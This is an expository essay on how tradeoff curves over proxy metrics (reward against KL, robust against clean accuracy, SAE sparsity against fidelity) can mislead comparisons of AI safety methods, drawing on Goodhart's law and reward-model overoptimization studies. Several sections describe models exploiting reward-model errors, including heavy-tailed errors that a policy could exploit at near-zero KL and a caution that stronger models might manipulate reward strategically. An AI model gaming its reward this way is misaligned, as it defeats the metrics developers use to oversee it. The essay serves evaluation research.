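# When tradeoff curves on proxy metrics mislead comparisons of AI safety methods

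## What does it mean for one safety method to beat another on a tradeoff curve?

Most AI safety methods have an adjustable setting, and turning it up improves one quantity but worsens another. A tradeoff curve, or frontier, shows the best value of one quantity that a method reaches at each level of the other as its developers vary the setting. To compare two methods, researchers draw both curves on one graph and tend to prefer the method that does better on one quantity at the same level of the other.

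The axes usually show proxy metrics, which people measure in place of what matters to them because proxies are easy to obtain. They care about how well a method performs on a downstream task, the practical job they want it for, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a hidden flaw in a model. A method that beats another on the proxies may not beat it on the task, and the graph doesn't show whether it does.

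One curve dominates another if it is at least as good at every level compared and better at some. The idea comes from optimisation with several goals. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) applies it to sets of options, calling set A better than set B if A has, for every option in B, one that is at least as good on all counts, and also has some option that nothing in B equals or exceeds. (The paper reserves "dominates" for a stricter relation, in which A has a strictly superior option for every option in B.) When one curve dominates, we can compare the methods without deciding how much of one quantity is worth giving up for the other. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the level at which one plans to run the method.

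Psychology has long distinguished two ways a metric can go wrong. It can be unreliable, giving different answers when someone repeats the measurement, or invalid, measuring something other than what people take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges of other models' output, ties unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Averaging over more runs shrinks random error but not systematic error, so a curve with narrow error bars may still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several parts of validity for AI evaluation: whether a test covers its whole subject, whether its scores track an outside criterion, and whether they agree with related measures and disagree with unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this last check to 56 benchmarks, some of them safety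 benchmarks. For tradeoff curves, tracking the outside criterion matters most, and that criterion is the downstream task.

### Three families of curve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a model of human preferences. Developers start from a reference model, the language model as it stands before RLHF. They show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Then they train the language model to earn more reward without drifting too far. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

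average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. The curve plots reward against KL, and researchers trace it by varying β or by setting targets for the KL itself. Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 training runs in this way, with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for one of the algorithms. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so researchers trace its curve by varying n. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the field typically measures progress as more reward at a fixed KL, using KL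 as a stand-in for how much of the model's general ability survives. The reward can be either a proxy reward, which is the learned score that training optimises, or a gold reward, which is the score that an experimenter treats as the truth.

Adversarial training hardens a classifier against inputs that an attacker has altered. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance a shift of at most 0.031 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack, and the curve plots it against ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, train on a sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one that penalises the network when an attack changes its output. On a standard set of small photographs, raising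 the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91% to 82% and raised robust accuracy from 27% to 51%. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, distinguish this tradeoff curve from the accuracy-perturbation curve, which shows a single model's accuracy as the attack grows stronger. For language models, the nearest counterpart plots resistance to attack against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

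Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools for looking inside a language model. An SAE takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which is either active or inactive on a given input, and the hope is that a person can put a name to what each latent responds to. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, the activations x become a list of latent values h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second step rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

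‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Fidelity is how well the reconstruction preserves the original activations or the model's predictions. Researchers plot fidelity against L0 and trace the curve by sweeping λ or, in designs that fix the number of active latents at K, by sweeping K, as *Jumping Ahead* (2024) does. The practice is current: *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots fidelity at L0 values of 80 and 160. For many of the jobs people have in mind for SAEs, the obvious rival is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train directly on the activations.

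### Why a curve and not a single score

A method can easily improve its score on one metric by doing worse on another that isn't reported. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of equal width, labeled alternately negative and positive, and an attacker can move any point by the width of one stripe. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no errors on unaltered points, but the attacker can fool it on every one of them, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is 1/2. The constant classifier wins on robustness alone, even though it is useless. Plotting error on unaltered points as a second axis makes this visible, because the perfect classifier's error there is 0 and the constant classifier's is 1/2.

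The same reasoning holds for the other two families. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns against looking at reward alone, because a high reward may come with an unreasonably large KL. With SAEs, improving either sparsity or reconstruction accuracy usually worsens the other, as *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes, so an SAE can score well on one and poorly on the other.

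Curves are also practical. L0 and reconstruction error need no labels, whereas nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE against. Similarly, a reward model can score an answer far more cheaply than a panel of people could. But the curve is incomplete, since a method can score well on both metrics by doing worse on a third quantity that the curve doesn't show. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time and still provide no meaningful insight into the model. They call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs.

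### An invented example

Suppose we run two methods, A and B, each at three levels of sacrifice, where the sacrifice is whatever the method gives up. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Cost | A, proxy | B, proxy | A, task | B, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A dominates B on the proxy, leading by 0.10 at every cost, but trails B by 0.12 at every cost on the task. Even at its highest-cost setting, A does worse on the task than B does at its lowest-cost setting.

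Within either method, each extra 0.10 on the proxy goes with an extra 0.05 on the task, but the proxy is misleading for comparing the two methods. At a proxy score of 0.70, A scores 0.50 on the task and B scores 0.67. Medical statisticians have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual-level surrogates, which correlate with the outcome across patients, from trial-level surrogates, for which a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts its average effect on the outcome. Choosing between safety methods is like choosing between treatments, so it requires a trial-level proxy.

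### When dominance carries over

Dominance on the proxies does imply a win on the task if three conditions hold:

1. Both axes mean the same thing for both methods.
2. The downstream result improves with both axes over the range compared.
3. The methods do not differ in anything else the task depends on.

Let p be the proxy score, c the cost and T the result on the task. If p and c mean the same thing for both methods and nothing else affects T, then T = f(p, c), with the same f for both. If a higher proxy score and a lower cost each improve the result, f rises with p and falls with c. When A dominates B, every setting of B has a corresponding setting of A with the same cost and a proxy score at least as high. That setting of A gives a result at least as good, and a strictly better one if its proxy score is strictly higher. A can therefore match even B's best setting. The main strength of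 comparing by dominance is that this conclusion doesn't require knowing the exact form of f.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if they fail, A may do better on the task, for instance because the differences the curve misses happen to favour A.

Metrics with the same name can easily measure different things. For example, 50% robust accuracy against a weak attack is not equivalent to 50% against a strong one. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues sum KL over a whole answer, so their figures are on a different scale from KL averaged per word.

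Improving on both axes can make the task result worse past some point, or leave it unchanged. McCoppin and colleagues illustrate the second case with a program that reads handwriting to sort post, where an error rate above 5% costs a business more than the labour it saves. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% improves the metric, but the business still can't use the program. Choosing a method because it dominates within such a range does no harm, but it brings no practical benefit.

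The requirement that nothing else differs is the hardest to meet, partly because the scores on the axes are averages. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAE reconstructions can have exactly the same squared error and the same L0 while each is better than the other at some task. This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose one reconstruction has an error only in the first coordinate, and the other has an error of the same size only in the second. A task that reads only the first coordinate will then do better with the second reconstruction, even though the total errors are equal.

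The same problem has reversed the sign of a result in medicine. Doctors used irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for cardiac death, and a drug that suppressed them won approval. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts how follow-up trials then linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a numerical example in which this happens even though the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a good surrogate reading from 2% to 99%, but the reading hardly affects their survival. In the other 30%, it lowers that chance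 from 98% to 79%, and their survival depends heavily on the reading. On average, the chance of a good reading rises by 62 percentage points and survival falls by about 5. Similarly, a safety method that gains on easy inputs and loses a little on dangerous ones would have an excellent tradeoff curve but make outcomes worse.

A breach of any one of the three conditions could explain the invented table. A lenient grader may have scored A, making its proxy scores 0.34 too high. After correction, the single rule T = 0.32 + 0.5p gives all six task results. Alternatively, the scores may be right, and B may improve the task result by 0.17 in a way the proxy does not measure. The rule may also be T = 1.17 − 1.2p + 0.17c, which gives the same six results, but with a higher proxy score lowering the task result and a higher supposed cost raising it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires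 outside evidence, such as scores for both methods from one grader, or runs of a single method that change the proxy while holding the cost constant.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four kinds, which is useful here because different conditions trigger each one.

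Selection alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, picking the highest score also selects for noise. For example, if both parts are normally distributed and noise makes up a quarter of the variance in scores, we should expect about three quarters of the winner's lead over the average to be real. The winner is still the best choice, but its score overstates its lead. Whether it remains the best choice depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough to give the noise a heavier tail than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

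Extremal Goodhart can also arise from selection alone. It occurs when the selected option falls outside the range where the old relation between proxy and goal holds, either because people fitted that relation to a narrow range or because the system works differently beyond it. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene and change the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, who exploits the fact that a choice will depend on the metric.

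*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The regressional kind still matters for tradeoff curves because it is the only kind that nobody can avoid.

Someone who uses tradeoff curves only to choose among finished methods is selecting. For example, picking an SAE from a public collection doesn't change any of the SAEs in it. This reader always faces regressional Goodhart effects, and also faces extremal ones if the winning curve extends beyond the range in which anyone has checked the proxy against the task. Causal Goodhart effects arise when people optimise the curve by adjusting a method until its line moves. Adversarial effects can affect even a reader who only selects, if someone else knows how the reader will choose, because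 a developer who wants a method adopted has a motive to improve whatever the graph displays.

However, most curves that readers see plot metrics that were optimised in training. Reward and KL are the two terms of the RLHF objective. Reconstruction error and sparsity are the two terms of the basic SAE loss, and the training method of Zhang and colleagues has one term for accuracy and one for robustness. Causal Goodhart may therefore already have occurred by the time anyone draws the graph. As for adversarial Goodhart, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged in 2022 that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their reward strategically, and cautioned that its fitted curves might break down for models that could.

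## What does a reward-against-KL curve measure?

A reward-against-KL curve plots two indirect measurements. The reward is usually the output of a learned model, and the KL is estimated from samples or, for best-of-n, calculated from a formula. How much a method's lead on the curve means therefore depends on how researchers obtain these numbers, and also on why they want to keep KL low.

### The objective and its exact solution

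In symbols, the RLHF objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The average runs over prompts and over the answers that π itself gives. The coefficient β is a price: at β = 0.1, a change to the model that costs one nat must add at least 0.1 to the average reward to be worth making.

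This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model is

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers and makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution is the reference model reweighted, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One can check this by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β), a relation that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use to track the progress of training. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π_β and the KL between them is zero.

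For example, suppose a reference model has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the solution gives the better answer 73% of the time, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.73 with a KL of 0.11 nats. At β = 0.25, it gives the better answer 98% of the time with a KL of 0.60 nats. The first 0.23 increase in reward requires 0.11 nats and the next 0.25 requires another 0.49, so the curve flattens as KL rises.

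Lowering β step by step traces the best possible curve. No other model can reach the same reward at a lower KL, because it would then score higher on the objective than the solution that maximises it. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead fix a minimum average reward and minimise KL, which gives a solution of the same form. They also point out that the objective doesn't require variety, so a model can stay close to the reference model in KL while concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. For instance, a model that discards the lower-scoring half of the reference model's answers to every prompt has a KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

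### Why KL counts as a cost

People give two reasons for penalizing KL. The first is that a model with a low KL from the reference model should keep that model's abilities. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL implies this, but they cite earlier work and don't test it themselves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) similarly says the penalty keeps answers plausible under the reference model and prevents degenerate text.

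The other reason for the KL penalty is that reward models make mistakes, especially on answers unlike those they were trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty for this reason, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls limiting such errors its main purpose. On this view, KL measures how much optimisation someone has applied.

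KL can be a poor measure of how well a model has kept its abilities. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that the reference model used 1% of the time. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL, and the model loses no ability. Suppose instead that training makes the model always fail on one kind of problem, where the reference model failed 1% of the time. The KL on each of those prompts is also 4.6 nats, but if they make up 1% of all prompts, the average is only 0.046. The harmless change adds a hundred times as much KL as the harmful one, because KL depends on how improbable the new behaviour was under the reference model, not on whether it matters.

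KL also measures optimisation only roughly. Best-of-n only selects by reward, whereas training can change a model in ways that have little to do with reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, uses far more KL than best-of-n. PPO and best-of-n at the same KL, such as five nats, therefore don't put the same amount of optimisation pressure on the reward model.

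### The KL of best-of-n

For best-of-n, researchers commonly compute KL from n alone, with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.91.

We can derive the formula by ranking all the reference model's answers to a prompt by reward. Each answer has a rank u, the share of answers that score no higher than it does. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u is the largest of n such draws, which has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of the logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the answers that best-of-n picks. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This depends only on n, not on the language model or the reward model.

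The derivation treats u as continuous, and so assumes that the n draws never repeat an answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is the model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 16 the true KL is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. As n increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true KL never exceeds log 2.

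The win rate in this example also stops rising. Beirami and colleagues define it as the chance that the chosen answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half. They prove that it can't exceed n/(n + 1), which is 0.94 at n = 16. With only two possible answers, it levels off at 0.75 because half of the fresh answers tie with the chosen one.

The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ at one in a million. Using Google's Gemma 9B model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20 for prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimator that also uses ε, the probability that the reference model gives to the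 winning answer. It approaches the old formula when nε is small and log(1/ε) when nε is large. They conjecture that on average it never understates the true KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this.

The formula can only overstate KL, so any error places best-of-n too far to the right on the graph. If best-of-n still wins, its true margin is at least as large as the graph shows. If another method narrowly beats it, that error may explain the win. This seems most likely on prompts with stock answers, which may well include harmful requests that the model refuses.

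KL also doesn't measure how much computation a method uses. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a fixed reward. If a share w of the reference model's answers reach that reward, the KL is exactly log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At 1.84 nats, the KL of best-of-16, rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of 0.92 and best-of-16 has one of up to 0.94, so best-of-16 is ahead on the curve. But best-of-16 needs 16 draws, while rewind-and-repeat needs about six on average. If rewind-and-repeat also averages 16 draws, its win rate rises to 0.97 and the ranking reverses.

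### The KL of a trained model

No such formula exists for a trained model. The exact KL is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over them. This plain estimator is right on average, but the log ratio can be negative for a single answer, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative.

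Many RLHF libraries use John Schulman's variant, which adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each term. This addition averages to zero, so in theory the estimate stays unbiased, and it keeps every term from going negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares both estimators with a new one, using GPT-2, a small language model, trained to write positive film reviews. The new estimator still samples answers, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-word distributions over the whole vocabulary. The table shows the estimated KL in nats and its standard deviation.

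| Estimator | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Schulman's estimator does badly here because the trained model has almost stopped giving some answers that the reference model gives often, in this case negative reviews. When one of them turns up in the sample, the ratio π_ref/π is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. In a simulation by Tang and Munos with 100 possible outcomes, Schulman's estimator was more accurate than the plain one. The two distributions there were much closer together, so the estimator may be adequate early in training and unreliable later. On a tradeoff curve, the gap between 6.76 and 6.28 would shift the same model by about half a nat along the KL axis.

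Noise can also change the models themselves, because training uses an estimate of how the KL would change with each adjustment. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with their own, less noisy one, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Both groups used the same reward, algorithm and objective. Models trained with the less noisy estimator made up 76% of the joint frontier of all 36, and 95% of the part below 5 nats. If two research teams compare their methods and one happens to use a better estimator, the resulting difference in the curves will appear to come from the method. The experiment used a small model and an easy task, however, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

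**Whole answers and single tokens.** The KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token (a word or piece of a word). A KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 50-token answer and 10 nats over a 500-token answer. A method that makes answers longer without changing the KL per token will therefore move to the right on a graph of whole-answer KL, but not on a graph of KL per token.

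The distinction also affects training. In the usual arrangement, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and a penalty applies to each token. These penalties add up to the whole-answer penalty, so splitting it this way is not a problem in itself. However, some implementations then adjust each token only for its own penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a true whole-answer penalty would also adjust each token for the divergence of every later token. Without that adjustment, an early word that leads to text the reference model would rarely produce is penalized too little.

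KL isn't symmetric. The usual axis shows KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers and is large when the trained model gives answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference model's answers and is large when the trained model has stopped giving answers that the reference model used to give. In the two-answer example, a model that always gives the better answer has a KL of 0.69 nats in the first direction and an infinite KL in the second. Someone worried about lost abilities might reasonably want to see the second as well. Papers differ on which direction they call "reverse" KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use the term for the first direction in *A Comedy of Estimators*, while Tang and Munos use it for the second.

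Some popular training code accidentally penalises the wrong direction of KL. The KL depends on the trained model through both the answers it samples and the probabilities it gives them, but code that simply differentiates an estimate of KL accounts only for the probabilities. Tang and Munos show that, as a result, the penalty averages out to zero with the plain estimator, while with Schulman's estimator, training penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). They found the reversed penalty harmless at low KL, where an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems traced nearly the same curve with it as with the correct penalty. The error mattered when the two models were far apart. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the reversed penalty did little to reduce KL(π ‖ π_ref).

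Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. They tested the plain estimator and Schulman's, putting each either in the reward or directly in the loss that training minimises. Only the plain estimator in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for whole-answer KL, and training with it was stable. Training was unstable with the plain estimator in the loss and collapsed with Schulman's in the reward. Schulman's in the loss was stable but biased. GRPO, a popular successor to PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, uses this last setup. The unbiased setup produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

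A KL estimator that works well for plotting a curve may work badly for training, and vice versa. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of KL but gives an unbiased gradient when the samples come from the current model. It proposes taking the value from Schulman's estimator and the gradient from the squared one. Readers of a published curve therefore can't tell from "trained with a KL penalty" which quantity the training limited, and it may not be the one on the axis.

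### How close do methods come to the best possible curve?

Because the exact solution is a reweighted reference model, researchers can estimate the best possible curve without training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this in May 2026 by drawing 10,000 answers to each prompt from the reference model, scoring them, and weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β). The weighted average reward minus the plain average is the largest possible gain at that β. The matching KL is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus log Z. Repeating the calculation for values of β between 0.01 and 10 gives the whole curve.

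They also prove that the largest possible gain equals β times the sum of the KLs in both directions. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the two KLs are 0.11 and 0.12 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.23. The square-root growth in KL that earlier work described is an upper bound on the gain, and the best model may not reach it.

They compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with this limit on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts with a model of 1 billion parameters. The other was answering prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, with a model of 7 billion parameters and a reward model trained on people's safety preferences. Best-of-n ran close to the limit at every KL on both tasks, and PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. These are the largest gains on the safety task, up to a KL of 9.14 nats:

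| | Largest reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% |

The figures for PPO and GRPO each come from the best of 13 settings. Across those settings, the largest reward gain ranged from 1.89 to 2.12 for GRPO and from 0.92 to 2.08 for PPO. The two methods are almost level at their best, but a study that tuned only GRPO carefully could easily have reported that it gained twice as much reward as PPO.

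Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The faulty penalties described above may explain part of GRPO's shortfall, but they probably aren't the whole explanation, because PPO usually applies its penalty through the reward and falls just as short. The limit is also an estimate. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the estimated KL can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is about where the safety curve ends. The method misses good answers too rare to appear in the sample, and it understates the achievable reward when samples are small.

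All the rewards in this comparison come from the reward model that the methods were optimising. The result shows that best-of-n is efficient, achieving nearly the highest reward possible from that model for a given KL divergence. If the reward model scores certain answers too highly, an efficient method will produce those too.

The same paper shows how errors in the reward affect the solution. If the reward model scores an answer 1 point too high, reweighting multiplies the answer's probability by an extra exp(1/β) before normalisation. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Small errors can therefore dominate at the high-KL end of the curve, where β is small.

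A reward model can also fit its training data perfectly and still make large errors. Suppose that raters compared refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding 100 points to every refusal would not change the fit, so the data would not rule out a reward model that vastly overrates refusing. Averaging several reward models is a common remedy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n of them the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the errors cancel on average, but an error that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from the same comparisons, would remain.

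### Large errors at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues show that whether a low KL limits the damage from a faulty reward model depends on how often extreme errors occur. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of usefulness and error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and usefulness isn't, some models reach an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the reference model.

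Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability t⁻². The reference model then has a 10⁻¹² chance of giving an answer whose error exceeds one million. Now take a model that behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and gives one of these answers the other 0.1%. Moving a small probability α onto answers with a much smaller reference probability q adds about α log(α/q) nats of KL divergence. Here that is 0.001 × log(10⁹), or about 0.02 nats, roughly a ninetieth of what the formula gives for best-of-16. The average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If error is unrelated to usefulness, average usefulness doesn't change, because the overrated answers are no more useful than any others.

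Rarer answers with larger errors require even less KL divergence. Moving a probability of one in a million onto errors above one billion also adds at least 1,000 to the reward, but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.00003 nats. On a tradeoff curve, such a model would dominate every method that doesn't exploit these errors. This doesn't work if the errors have a light tail. If the error exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, moving 0.001 of the probability onto errors above one million would increase the KL divergence by about 1,000 nats.

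The same arithmetic applies to dangerous answers as well as reward errors. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in 10¹² attempts and the trained model gives it once in 1,000, the trained model's KL from the reference is also only 0.02 nats. A rare and serious harm can therefore become much more common while KL stays very low.

The proof shows only that models like the one in the example exist, so training won't necessarily find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing during training. Capping the reward also rules out the problem, but it creates another if the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading AI with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a huge loss to an even larger one.

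They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one plot for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A chat model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured rewards rather than errors, so the tails of the errors can only be inferred.

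Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the best model ever more useful. This can fail without independence. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large, light-tailed errors on middling ones. If those errors have a longer tail than usefulness does, the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors in their favor, and selecting harder only finds more of them. Kwa and colleagues think that error and usefulness probably depend on each other in practice, because people may dislike the features that a reward model overrates.

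## Have methods that won on reward-against-KL curves produced better or safer models?

Testing whether a higher curve means a better model requires scoring the models with something other than the reward that training optimised. Human ratings are expensive, so most of the experiments use a large reward model instead. These experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about quality but very little about safety.

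### Proxy reward against gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. This let them track the gold reward as the proxy reward rose.

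The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL and R for the gain in gold reward over the reference model, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails at very low KL.

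Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where the gain is α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A proxy curve doesn't show where this decline begins. If best-of-n peaks at 2 nats for some proxy, then at 8 nats it does no better than the reference model, even though its proxy reward is about twice as high as at the peak.

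Larger proxies had a smaller β, so reward peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. Reward peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, much as stopping early would have done. A reader who chose by the proxy curve would therefore have preferred a setting that was no better and whose proxy score overstated its quality by more. The authors warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

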